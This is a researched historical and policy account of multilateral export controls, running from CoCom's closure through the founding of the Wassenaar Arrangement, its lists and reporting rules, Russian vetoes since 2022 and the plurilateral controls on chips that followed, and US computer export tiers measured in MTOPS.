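CoCom closed on 31 March 1994 without a successor. That day, the staff of its Paris secretariat reportedly still did not know what part, if any, they would have in future controls. Some people called the period that followed "NoCom".

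The controls continued because members agreed to keep using CoCom's lists. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's history of its founding, these lists became "a basis for global export controls on a national level". Lists drawn up to restrict sales to Communist countries now guided exports to any country. This combination of a country-neutral list and national discretion began as a stopgap that Wassenaar later adopted.

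Negotiators had also begun to write neutrality into the new regime. Nonpro Archive's *Pages 7-16 from FCO 177-1303* (2023), another summary of British files, includes a draft from December 1993. The draft said that the arrangements were not directed against any state or group of states, and it left each government to approve or refuse exports. Russia did not join the negotiations until September 1995, so it did not negotiate this wording as a participant. The drafters may still have had Russia in mind, since the Clinton administration intended from the start to include CoCom's former targets.

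Twenty-three states took part in the first phase of what they called the "New Forum". They were the CoCom members and six countries that had cooperated with CoCom from outside (Austria, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland). The participants divided the work among three groups, which handled goals and rules, lists, and administration. In October 1994 the Dutch chairman, Frans Engering, still expected to finish by the end of the year.

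### The bargain over Russia and Iran

Russia had said in January 1994 that it wanted to join. That spring, State Department officials replied that the United States would oppose its membership as long as Russia sold weapons to Iran. Yeltsin had told Clinton in Vancouver that he would forbid such sales or limit them to small arms, and in September 1994 he told Clinton that Moscow would end them. But Russia did not want to break its existing contracts to supply Iran with submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Its decision to sell Iran nuclear power reactors made agreement even harder.

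The dispute came to a head at a meeting in the Dutch town of Wassenaar on 21 and 22 December 1994. The Americans reportedly wanted to start the new regime without Russia. European governments refused because they thought the regime would be neither effective nor legitimate without Russia. They and Japan cared less about the Iranian contracts and were prepared to admit Russia first and settle that matter later.

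There were good arguments both for admitting Russia and for delaying its entry. A body meant to restrain arms exports would have a large gap if a supplier as important as Russia stayed outside. But Russia's wish to join gave Washington leverage that it would lose once Russia was admitted. Pyotr Litavrin, a Russian official, later accused the United States and Canada of delaying Russia's entry, with some sympathy from Britain, to gain political concessions. He acknowledged that they also wanted Russia to improve its export controls.

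In March 1995 the European Union's foreign ministers suggested inviting Russia into the talks. When Clinton and Yeltsin met in Moscow in May, Yeltsin agreed not to supply Iran with a centrifuge, a machine that can enrich uranium. They left the question of the reactor to a commission under Vice President Al Gore and Russian Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. Clinton said that the progress on weapons sales would let Russia become a founding member of the new regime, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents (1995).

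Gore and Chernomyrdin completed the deal in an aide-memoire at the end of June. Russia promised to sign no new arms contracts with Iran and to finish delivering existing orders by the end of 1999. The Arms Control Association reports that, in exchange, the United States supported Russia's participation in founding the new regime. Washington also promised not to impose sanctions over arms deals already under way. A report published by the Federation of American Scientists shortly before the meeting described a further assurance that Russia's deliveries under a 1988 contract would not give Iran new capabilities or alter the regional military balance.

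"We've resolved now completely the issue of Russian arms sales to Iran," a spokesman announced on 30 June, according to the State Department (1995). But in 1999 Russia told Washington that it would keep selling arms to Iran after the deadline, as the Clinton Presidential Library recounts, and the agreement became public in October 2000. Russia then withdrew from it. The United States had already delivered its side of the bargain, since Russia had by then been a member of Wassenaar for four years. The deal got the regime started with Russia as a member, but it was a poor way to stop the sales.

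### A failed first meeting, then 33 founders

Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia joined the negotiations in September 1995, bringing the number of participants to 28. On 19 December the 28 states agreed to establish the Wassenaar Arrangement, subject to their governments' approval. Russia mostly entered a regime that others had designed, having joined the main negotiations only about three months earlier. However, it also took part in an informal group on conventional arms with the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Italy, where the French and Russian delegations resisted American conditions.

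The first plenary meeting opened in Vienna on 2 April 1996, and the arrangement nearly collapsed there. Argentina, Romania and South Korea had joined, so 31 states now had to agree. They argued over undercutting, in which one member sells a good that another has refused to sell. Every delegation except Russia's wanted the seller to notify members when it granted the licence. Russia wanted to notify them only after completing the sale, when it would be too late to object.

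The United States refused to set up the secretariat until Russia gave way. "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization," one Western delegate said. In a second dispute, France and Germany resisted American efforts to name targets such as Iran and Iraq.

Commercial suspicion made things worse. Lelyveld later reported that Moscow had wanted to use other countries' refusals as sales leads. Many Russians believed that the United States was using export controls to take over Russian arms markets. French officials had made a similar complaint about American behaviour in CoCom.

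The delegates suspended the meeting until July. Engering stepped aside in frustration, and a Swedish diplomat, Staffan Sohlman, took over. With the arrangement in danger of collapse, Russia accepted the April text. Bulgaria and Ukraine also joined. On 12 July 1996 the 33 founding members approved the basic document, the Initial Elements, with the new controls to start on 1 November. They still could not agree on who should run the secretariat, because neither the American nor the German candidate had enough support.

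### Why the text names no target

Wassenaar's members had four states in mind: Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. In September 1994 the negotiators agreed that any government wishing to join must have "responsible" export policies towards these "pariah" countries. The arrangement's founding text, the Initial Elements, names none of them and says that the arrangement is not directed against any state.

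Davis said in January 1996 that all participants had national policies against selling arms to the four countries, and that Washington would insist on the same from new members. The United States would have preferred to name the four. Most of the other governments wanted a general commitment to security and stability, with each country choosing its own targets.

A longer list of targets would have been even harder to agree on. The researcher Owen Greene compared the lists of sensitive destinations that Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States used in their own licensing. The lists contained 73 countries in total, but only 28 were on all four. These four governments were close allies that had worked together in CoCom for decades, and they did not include Russia.

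Lipson attributes the neutral wording to the negotiators' wish to distance themselves from CoCom, which had openly targeted a bloc, and to their disagreement over which states to treat as dangerous. He also finds that the two regimes differed in principle, because CoCom targeted countries for being Communist, while a state became a Wassenaar pariah through its behaviour, such as supporting terrorism or seeking nuclear weapons, and could in theory lose that status.

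However, the members themselves judged that behaviour. Lipson cites a press report that in December 1997 they designated the same four states as "dangerous countries" where they should prevent arms build-ups, though he notes that formally naming targets remained difficult.

### China stays outside

China had also been one of CoCom's targets, and for a time it seemed China might follow Russia into the new regime. In April 1994 Reuters reported that Engering had a mandate to open talks with China, Poland and several other countries about joining at a later stage. Japan hoped China would be a founding member. The United States did not expect this, though it kept China informed, and China never formally took part in the negotiations.

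Clinton administration officials said in 1995 and 1996 that the members had not invited China because it exported arms to Iran and Pakistan and fell short of other membership criteria. These were serious objections under the agreed rules. But Russia had also been selling arms to Iran, and the United States spent more than a year negotiating with Russia to find terms on which it could join.

Russia was probably included and China left out because the existing participants needed Russia more. European governments refused to start without Russia, and there is no sign that any government took the same position on China. James Lewis, in an article for CEPA, a US think tank, recalls that negotiators dismissed the question of China's membership because it was then a small producer. Russia was also more willing to reach agreement with the West than it is now. The criteria were open to any country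 on paper, but they did not oblige anyone to offer China a bargain like Russia's.

### Critics who wanted tighter controls

Two weeks before CoCom closed, Henry Sokolski (1994) argued in *Proliferation*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, that governments were giving up too much. He had run a Pentagon office that worked to stop the spread of missiles. He accepted that basic personal computers could be controlled less strictly, but thought the new regime should be able to put pressure on Russia and China as well as on states such as Iran.

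Sokolski made four demands of CoCom's successor. It should name Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as forbidden destinations for sensitive goods. Major arms suppliers should notify the other members before shipping key items to the Middle East, South Asia or China. No member should make a sale that another had refused. The members should be able to expel a state that broke the guidelines or threatened another member's security. Sokolski called this last condition neutral, though he designed it with Russia in mind. Since Russia and Ukraine both joined in 1996, the condition would have covered a Russian threat to Ukraine.

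Sokolski also opposed licence requirements that applied only to certain countries, because smugglers could route goods through third countries. He wanted governments to require a licence for a sensitive item wherever it was going. His example was the Condor II, a missile project based in Argentina that served Egyptian and Iraqi customers and obtained parts from Europe and the United States by falsifying export papers. Most European governments required licences for missile technology even for trade with each other, so officials could stop a shipment once they found that the stated buyer was false.

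Like the later AI Diffusion Rule, his plan combined a licence requirement for every destination with much harsher treatment of some. The negotiators rejected the named targets but did not get the stricter common rules he wanted in return. But his plan needed other governments' agreement, and several had opposed far milder American proposals.

Paul Freedenberg, who had run export controls at the Commerce Department under President Ronald Reagan, was more resigned. He told Congress in January 1995 that the allies' resentment of American domination left the United States little choice but to accept a body without "anywhere near the discipline, the structure, or the coherence that CoCom had". Davis, who had negotiated for the administration, conceded a year later that the result "falls short of US goals". In 1997 an editorial in *Defense News* complained that a forum meant to restrain arms exports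 had become merely a place to exchange information about them.

### Security, bargaining or norms?

Lipson tested three explanations from international relations scholarship for why governments closed CoCom and then built a larger, looser body in its place. He concluded that each was partly right.

The first, realism, explains cooperation through power and security. On this view, governments cooperate because they face a common threat or because a dominant state makes them. This explains why CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, but not why 33 states set up a successor when they could not agree on which countries threatened them. American leadership mattered, but the United States did not get the named targets or advance notice of arms sales that a dominant state should have been able to get.

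One version of realism holds that weaker states join an organisation to gain a say and avoid domination by a stronger state. Wassenaar's lack of a veto fits this idea, because it protected other members from American objections. Lipson doubted this explanation because he thought that by the 1990s the United States had little power to punish its richer allies for refusing to cooperate, so they had less reason to seek such protection.

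The bargaining explanation, which scholars call neoliberalism, starts from what each government hoped to gain from membership, including better access to Western technology. A South Korean official expected membership to encourage exchanges of advanced technology such as supercomputers. Bulgaria lobbied hard to join after it was initially refused.

But applying bargaining theory requires knowing what kind of problem the members are trying to solve. If each of them can profit by secretly breaking the rules, they need monitoring and penalties. If they mainly need to agree on common standards, and have little reason to cheat afterwards, penalties may do more harm than good. Lipson found that the Americans saw Wassenaar as the first kind of problem and the Europeans saw it as the second. Bargaining theory takes such views as given, so it cannot explain why they differed.

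Lipson therefore gave more weight than most analysts to norms, an approach called constructivism. In this view, governments joined partly because they believed that responsible states control their exports and belong to international institutions. This could explain why Wassenaar was open to any state that met its criteria, and why so many joined. It also fits the policy of Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, who wanted his country to belong to the "civilized" Western community. Lipson admits that the theory does not make clear how to create a shared understanding among governments that lack one.

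The norms explanation also does not easily account for China, which stayed outside a regime that called itself non-discriminatory. Professions of shared identity are also hard to separate from self-interest. At their Vancouver meeting, Yeltsin called Clinton a friend and partner and gave him five pages of complaints about restrictions. The negotiations over Iran suggest that bargaining explains Russia's entry better than norms do, while norms help explain why the regime was open to Russia at all.

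In an earlier study, *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, Cupitt and Grillot (1997) question whether CoCom was failing. They divided the members' cooperation into six categories and compared 1985–89 with 1990–94. Cooperation increased in most categories during the last years of the Cold War, and in all six after 1989, even as the members lost their common enemy. They argue that the members had come to see themselves as a community of liberal states, and that this explains the increase better than conventional theories do.

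The finding is strong evidence against the idea that CoCom closed because its members could no longer work together, but the explanation for the finding is less certain. By 1991 the members had removed about two-thirds of the controls in place at the start of 1990, including many that had caused arguments, and governments can cooperate more easily on a short list they all believe in. Comparing the two periods cannot easily separate the effect of a new sense of community from the effect of having less to disagree about.

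## What the Wassenaar Arrangement requires, and how Russia has blocked some additions to its lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement mainly requires its members to control exports of the goods on its lists and to tell one another about some of the sales they approve or refuse. All 42 members must agree before a list can change. They still amend the lists every year, but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 they have failed to agree on several technologies that Western governments want to control. Many of those governments have adopted the controls on their own.

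### What the lists cover

The Munitions List has 22 categories of military items, from small arms to warships, and includes the equipment, software and know-how for making them. The Dual-Use List has nine categories, among them electronics, computers, sensors and aerospace. Each of these categories covers finished goods, the equipment for making and testing them, materials, software, and "technology", which means technical know-how.

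Some dual-use items also appear on a Sensitive List because they are key elements of advanced conventional weapons. The most important of these are on a Very Sensitive List, which includes stealth materials and advanced radar, according to the Arms Control Association. Members have promised "extreme vigilance" when exporting very sensitive items, but each member decides what conditions that requires.

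An item qualifies for the Dual-Use List if it is a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members then consider four more points, which the Wassenaar Arrangement sets out in its listing criteria:

- whether buyers can get the item from countries outside the regime
- whether governments can control its export effectively
- whether experts can describe it clearly and objectively
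- whether another regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, already controls it.

None of these criteria depends on who the buyer is, whereas CoCom defined a controlled computer partly by how advanced it thought Soviet computers were.

Taking outside suppliers into account makes the list depend on which countries belong to the regime. If a major producer is not a member, its goods count as available elsewhere, which is an argument for removing them from the list. China, which is not a member, was a small producer of advanced goods when Wassenaar began in 1996 and is now a large one, so this argument should apply to more items than it did then.

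Some members do not treat the Dual-Use List as a list of goods they must control. According to a footnote to the founding text, Russia and Ukraine view it as a "reference list" for selecting goods that could help a country build weapons. The footnote also named France until 2009, when the French government asked the other members to remove the mention.

### How a proposal becomes a control

Only a government can propose a change, but the idea may come from a defence ministry that notices a new technology missing from the list, or from a company that needs a licence for a product its foreign competitors can sell freely. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) describes what happens next.

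A government proposing a change to the lists fills in a form with 13 sections, including the current wording, the proposed wording, a technical justification and answers to the listing criteria. In a 2007 proposal, for example, a government argued that fibre lasers were light and efficient enough for portable weapons that could dazzle people using magnifying sights or night-vision equipment.

Governments usually upload their proposals to a secure system in early March. Officials and technical specialists discuss them in the Expert Group, where a poll at the end of the first formal session shows each country's position. Over the summer, smaller groups look for wording and thresholds that everyone can accept. If the Expert Group agrees in the autumn, the proposal goes to the plenary, a two-day meeting in December where the regime makes its formal decisions. Each government then has to change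 its own rules, which can take almost another year.

The Expert Group considers about 60 proposals in a typical year. Under an unwritten rule, a proposal can remain under consideration for three years, after which its sponsor must withdraw it and start again with a new version. A few countries do much of the work. The United States, Britain and Russia typically send ten or more delegates each, while Latvia, Luxembourg and Malta rarely send any.

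One objection can stop a proposal at any stage, and states were using this power to obstruct changes long before the current dispute with Russia. Eight years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Evans reported that several states had blocked every change in a given year to make a wider political point.

### What members must report

Members report on their exports to countries outside the regime. The founding text sets different deadlines for different goods:

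| What a member reports | Goods covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries of arms | Eight categories, from tanks to small arms | Every six months |
| Refused licences | Dual-Use List | Combined report twice a year |
| Refused licences | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Individual report, preferably within 30 days and at most 60 |
| Licences granted or transfers made | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Combined report twice a year |
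| A licence for a sale that another member has refused | Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Preferably within 30 days and at most 60 |

A report of a refusal is called a denial notification. For a sensitive item, it normally gives the buyer's name and address, the stated use and the reason for refusal. For an ordinary dual-use item, it gives the destination and quantity but need not identify the buyer. Members keep all this information confidential.

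The last row of the table covers undercutting, an issue that nearly wrecked the regime's first meeting in 1996. Suppose the Netherlands refuses to sell a sensitive sensor to a buyer outside the regime, and Italy approves an essentially identical sale a year later. Italy doesn't need Dutch consent, but it must tell the other members within 60 days of granting the licence. By then the sensor may already have arrived. The duty to notify lapses three years after the original refusal. It doesn't apply to goods that are only on the ordinary Dual-Use List, so one member can undercut another on those without telling the others.

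### No veto, inspections or penalties

Because each state licenses its own exports, a Wassenaar member that dislikes another's sale can only complain.

*Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, an article from the US think tank CSIS, gives an example of what can happen without a veto. In the 1990s China launched Project 909 to develop its own chips. Manufacturers in Japan, the Netherlands and Germany quickly sold China sensitive chipmaking equipment, while American officials were still discussing whether to let US companies do the same.

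Wassenaar has no inspectors either. In 2007 the members agreed on a list of measures for checking how buyers use controlled goods, including visits after delivery. These visits are optional. According to the text, they depend on mutual consent, nobody can enforce them, and their only benefit is to provide information for future licensing decisions. The regime also has no penalty for a member that ignores the lists or fails to report a sale.

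Sharing information can still be useful. In 1996 the UN Security Council called on all states to stop supplying arms to the warring parties in Afghanistan. Wassenaar's members exchanged information that December and established that none of them supplied those parties as a matter of national policy. They relied only on each other's statements, but a government that makes such a statement to 32 others may find it harder to approve a sale later.

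### Common lists, unequal licensing

The control lists are country-neutral, but members still rank destinations when they license exports. Guidelines from 2006 explicitly permit this by allowing governments to issue general licences, which let companies ship unlimited quantities of certain listed goods to a chosen group of countries without applying each time.

The European Union has a general licence of this kind, EU001. According to The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), it covers eligible shipments to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland (with Liechtenstein), Britain and the United States. Iceland is on this list although it doesn't belong to Wassenaar. India, South Korea, Turkey, Mexico and Argentina are all Wassenaar members but are not on it. Joining the regime therefore doesn't guarantee easier access to other members' goods.

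The United States also ranks destinations. Most of its licence exceptions do not cover very sensitive items, but limited ones are available for the European Union, Japan and Canada, according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a guide for US exporters.

In 1998 Wassenaar's members approved a common set of questions to help them decide whether a country was building up a dangerous stock of conventional weapons. The questions cover the country's military doctrine, whether it is buying more than it seems to need, and whether it might use force to assert a territorial claim. A government could apply them to an ally as easily as to a rival. But the questions are not binding and have no fixed order of priority. Two members could answer them differently for the same buyer, and one could approve a sale that the other refused without either breaking a rule.

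### India joined and China did not

The conditions for joining are also formally neutral. Members consider an applicant's industry, the quality of its export controls, whether it uses the Wassenaar lists, and whether it adheres to agreements such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The founding text calls these "factors" to consider, which leaves members a lot of room for judgement. The 2014 guidelines for applicants confirm that members assess each application at their own discretion.

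India benefited from that discretion, joining in December 2017 although it had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia, the United States, France and Germany had supported its application. Six years later an Indian diplomat, Jaideep Mazumdar, chaired the plenary. During the Cold War, by contrast, CoCom officials had placed India among the countries with weak export controls and few shared aims.

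No country has joined since. Chile, for example, has been a candidate since 2015. After each plenary from 2022 to 2025, the chair reported that members had reviewed "current membership applications", without naming the applicants or explaining the delay.

China has never been a member. It makes both arms and industrial equipment, and unlike India it has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the published criteria don't obviously rule it out. They do allow objections to its export policies, which American officials raised in the 1990s. Any member can also block an applicant for any reason. India's case suggests that political support from the major powers matters more than meeting every criterion, and China would need the support of the United States.

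Because China is not a member of Wassenaar, Germany must notify the other members if it refuses to sell a sensitive camera to a company in Shanghai for reasons relevant to Wassenaar's purposes. It doesn't have to report refusing the same sale to a company in Moscow, because Russia is a member. China also has no vote on the lists, although it is free to copy them. György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, calls the lists a "public good" open to every country and mentions regular discussions with 45 non-members (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*).

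### The trouble with defining spyware

In December 2013 the members added internet surveillance systems to the Dual-Use List, along with controls related to "intrusion software", which defeats the protections of a computer or network to extract or change data. They wanted to control a harmful activity as well as a military capability, by stopping Western companies from selling spying tools to governments that abuse human rights.

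But security researchers use many of the same techniques. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. A researcher who discovers a flaw in a program may need to show its maker, often in another country, how an attacker could exploit it. Metasploit, a popular tool for testing networks, might have needed an export licence under one reading of the new rules, according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). Google warned in 2015 that an American proposal to implement the controls would make the world less secure.

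An engineer can measure a laser's power without knowing who will buy it, but code alone doesn't show whether a hacker has the network owner's permission. Because the definition described what the software did, it could fit both a spy's tools and a security tester's.

The members took until December 2017 to fix part of the problem. They exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from two entries that control technical know-how. According to The Register, the first exemption lets people analyse a flaw and discuss it with those responsible for fixing it, and the second lets them exchange information needed to resolve an incident. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who took part in the talks, said that sharing this information across borders would no longer require a licence.

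The exemptions depend on what people are doing with the information, so the members had in effect added an end-use test to a technical list. The fix was sensible, but it makes the rule harder to apply because a licensing officer now has to consider the exporter's purpose as well as the product.

### What Russia has blocked since 2022

Wassenaar's plenaries continued to change the lists, so SWP, a foreign policy research institute in Berlin, overstated the case in 2023 when it described the arrangement as frozen by Russia's actions.

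The 2022 plenary met nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, with both countries still members. It was the first plenary since 2019, because the pandemic had prevented meetings. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) reports new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, and updated controls on high-performance computers. In 2023 the members added equipment for making certain electronic components (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes*, 2023). In 2024 they added sub-orbital spacecraft and know-how for producing metal powders used in advanced 3D printing (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes*, 2024).

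The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no newly adopted controls, although the statements of the three previous years all did. Members updated or clarified entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic materials. They also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. These statements give only highlights, so the omission is weak evidence that members have stopped adding controls. They scheduled their next plenary for December 2026.

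Russia has vetoed several proposed additions to the lists, according to *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The chapter adds that a growing number of states, and the EU, have responded by adopting controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed in Wassenaar. Because the negotiations are confidential, these later controls are the best public guide to what Russia blocked. They cover quantum computers, advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and some kinds of 3D printing. Russia may not have vetoed every item on the national lists, since some proposals may have failed for other reasons or run out of time.

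CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* suggests that Russia values its membership partly for the status and partly because it can block proposals that would harm its economy or security. Sanctions have given Russia another reason to object to new controls. The EU prohibits, with some exceptions, the sale to Russia of anything on the EU dual-use list, which incorporates Wassenaar's decisions. Before the war, European suppliers needed a licence to sell Russia a newly listed item. Now they usually can't sell it there at all, so by agreeing to a new control Russia would help extend the sanctions against itself.

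### Parallel controls outside the regime

The United States and 37 other countries had already imposed export controls on Russia after the invasion, outside Wassenaar or any other formal regime. SWP writes that this broke a long-standing taboo, especially in Europe, where many governments had been reluctant to go beyond Wassenaar's lists.

They used the same approach in 2024 for the stalled proposals. France introduced national controls on quantum computing and advanced chips in February. Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, Australia, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway followed with new or wider controls between March and October, according to CSIS. All ten had belonged to CoCom.

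These controls are plurilateral: a group of willing states adopts them in parallel without the agreement of a whole regime. They are often very similar. Spain, for instance, controls quantum computers with more than 34 qubits, their basic units, if their error rates are low enough. Other governments introduced similar rules with so little explanation that journalists called them mysterious. The most likely reason for the similarity is that the governments were using texts they had already discussed in Wassenaar.

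On 6 September 2024 the United States introduced controls on a group of emerging technologies, with a licence exception for exports to countries that had equivalent controls. The exception gave other countries an incentive to adopt the same controls. If Japan controls a type of quantum equipment in the same way, for example, an American company can ship that equipment to Japan without applying for a licence. CSIS counted 24 technologies and eleven eligible countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia), though not every country qualified for every technology.

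This exception is country-neutral in one respect, because a country qualifies by adopting equivalent controls. CoCom made non-members a similar offer by taking into account their willingness to control re-exports. But the United States decides which controls are equivalent, and the American official responsible said the purpose was to coordinate with "like-minded partners". China would be very unlikely to receive the exception just by copying the American text.

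The European Commission can update the EU list only to reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under international regimes or treaties, so a Russian objection at Wassenaar could also keep an item off the EU list. To get around this, the Commission proposed in January 2024 that the member states confirm among themselves that they were committed to controlling the blocked items. The Commission would then add those items to the list.

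The member states gave this confirmation in May 2025, and the EU created a separate "500 series" for the new entries, which included quantum computers and very powerful chips. A second group of commitments followed in April 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* describes these as accepted "within the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar as a whole had never adopted the controls. The other members could still make such commitments even though Russia could block a decision by the regime.

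AI chips are now on the EU's list through this route. The EU measures them by Total Processing Performance (TPP), an American unit that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000. The EU already controlled chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. On 20 November 2026 it added data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, according to The National Law Review. These entries name no country, but licensing still favours the destinations covered by EU001.

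The new controls may also spread beyond the EU. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) predicts that Norway will copy them because it keeps its own list aligned with the EU's.

### "Wassenaar minus one"

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", which would either remove Russia or work around it. CSIS compares three ways of doing this.

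Expelling Russia is the least practical option. Henry Sokolski called in 1994 for a power to expel members, but the founding text doesn't contain one. The members would have to agree unanimously, and Russia would almost certainly not vote for its own removal. An attempt might also drive away countries that want to keep working with Russia.

A new regime would avoid Russia's veto. It could also include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have important chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar, as CSIS points out. These three already follow similar controls, however, so the gain might be smaller than it looks. But many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and replacing those lists would take years of negotiation.

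A new regime could exclude Russia and its veto, but even one made up entirely of American allies would have to decide how far to restrict China. SWP reports that many Europeans saw a coalition explicitly opposed to Chinese interests as a provocation that could damage their trade with China. William Reinsch, a CSIS trade specialist, has testified that governments struggle to agree on what to control beyond a few obvious items such as stealth technology.

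European industry groups disagreed about what to do. VDMA, which represents more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted governments to adopt the controls discussed in Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish associations preferred a separate EU regime. Finland's main employers' association complained that the blockage had produced a growing number of mismatched national rules.

Continuing with plurilateral controls is the easiest course, because governments need neither Russia's permission nor a new organisation to start. The Wassenaar lists also stay in place for everything the members still agree on. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing regimes, which suggests many governments still value them.

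But a small group can control a technology only if it includes the main suppliers. SWP cites commercial satellites as a cautionary example. In 1999 the United States adopted stricter controls on them than other countries did, and over the next decade its share of the market fell from 73% to 25%. Other causes may have contributed, but the US government concluded that the controls had harmed the American space industry without protecting the technology. SWP therefore sees an advantage in Wassenaar's broad membership, which includes Russia and India.

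The parallel controls are a reasonable response to a regime that one member can block, and they now cover AI chips, which Wassenaar's members could not agree to control in the same way. CoCom's former members also do much of the rule-writing again. Russia can no longer veto these rules, and neither Russia nor China helps write them.

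## Limits on computer exports by performance and country, 1980s–2021

CoCom's members argued for years about computer controls, which Western governments kept after CoCom closed. Officials decided which computers to control by calculating their speed, which doesn't depend on the buyer. But the United States, whose companies dominated the market for the fastest computers, set very different limits for different countries. It also had to keep raising those limits because ordinary computers kept exceeding them.

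### How officials measured a computer

Until the late 1980s, supercomputers were fairly easy to control because they were few, large and dependent on long-term support from the seller, which made it hard to buy and run one in secret. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, call this the first joint attempt to stop the spread of weapons by controlling supercomputers. Unlike CoCom's embargo, the agreement covered sales to non-Communist countries.

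The agreement relied on informal guidelines, and American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced them less strictly. As smaller machines began to match supercomputers, the manufacturers lobbied for a precise definition of a supercomputer. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second. In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced it with limits of 100, 150 and 300 million, depending on the buyer's country, according to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998).

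From August 1991 the United States used a broader measure called Composite Theoretical Performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It covered arithmetic on both whole numbers and floating-point numbers, and added together the contributions of a machine's processors. Officials could rate a computer without testing it. But the rating was a theoretical peak that ignored how fast the computer could fetch data from memory, so two computers with the same rating could run the same program at different speeds.

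CoCom used this measure to judge which controls were still worthwhile. In May 1991 its members concluded that the best computers available from outside CoCom reached only 26 MTOPS. In 1992 the US Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one of 195 MTOPS, and by 1993 ordinary American workstations were reaching that level.

President Clinton raised the definition to 2,000 MTOPS in autumn 1993. Japan protested that the United States had acted alone, and went only as far as 1,500. The United States lowered its own licensing limit to 1,500 in February 1994, which Johnston attributes to lobbying by the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

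### Four groups of countries

In October 1995 Clinton announced a new system of computer export controls that sorted countries into four tiers. It took effect in January 1996, a few months before the Wassenaar Arrangement's members approved its founding text.

| Tier | Main members in 1996 | When an exporter needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
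| 2 | South America, South Korea, most of South-East Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and about 45 others | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or weapons-related buyers and uses; above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Sales essentially prohibited |

An American company could sell a computer rated at 5,000 MTOPS to a German carmaker, a Brazilian bank or a Chinese weather service without a licence. It needed a licence to sell the same machine to a Chinese weapons laboratory, and it could not sell one to an Iranian hospital at all.

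Officials placed countries in tiers using six criteria, which GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, lists. They considered:

- weapons programmes and other security threats
- membership of non-proliferation regimes
- the quality of the country's own export controls
- its overall relations with the United States
- UN sanctions
- its licensing history.

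Most of these criteria concern what a country does, and some countries changed tiers. The United States moved Romania from tier 3 to tier 2 in 2000 and decided in 2002 to move Latvia from tier 3 to tier 1. Tier 3 also included Israel, a close American partner, so the tiers did not simply separate friends from enemies. But one criterion, "overall relations with the United States", is openly political, and the United States applied all six itself.

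The government did not assess how countries in each tier might use faster computers against American interests. A former Defense Department official told GAO that nobody had asked the department to do so. Officials also could not explain why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers in tier 3.

### Who was the buyer?

In tier 3, the need for a licence could depend on whether the buyer was civilian or military, and the exporter had to find out which. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had bought several computers from the Californian company Silicon Graphics for the Chelyabinsk-70 nuclear weapons laboratory. The company had no export licence for them. According to press reports, the computers were rated at about 4,500 MTOPS, more than twice the military limit.

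The head of Silicon Graphics said that Russian officials had told the company the computers were for environmental science. But the laboratory's own website showed that it helped design nuclear explosives, and a 1995 US Commerce Department directory listed it as a weapons facility. IBM computers reached another Russian weapons laboratory. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking US export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

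There were similar worries about China. Johnston recounts a report that Chinese buyers had obtained machines of about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit for military buyers, and added circuit boards to make them faster. This is plausible but unproven. In 1998, GAO asked US agencies for evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers, and the agencies provided none. A Chinese military buyer could also have evaded the rules more simply, by posing as a civilian to get a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS.

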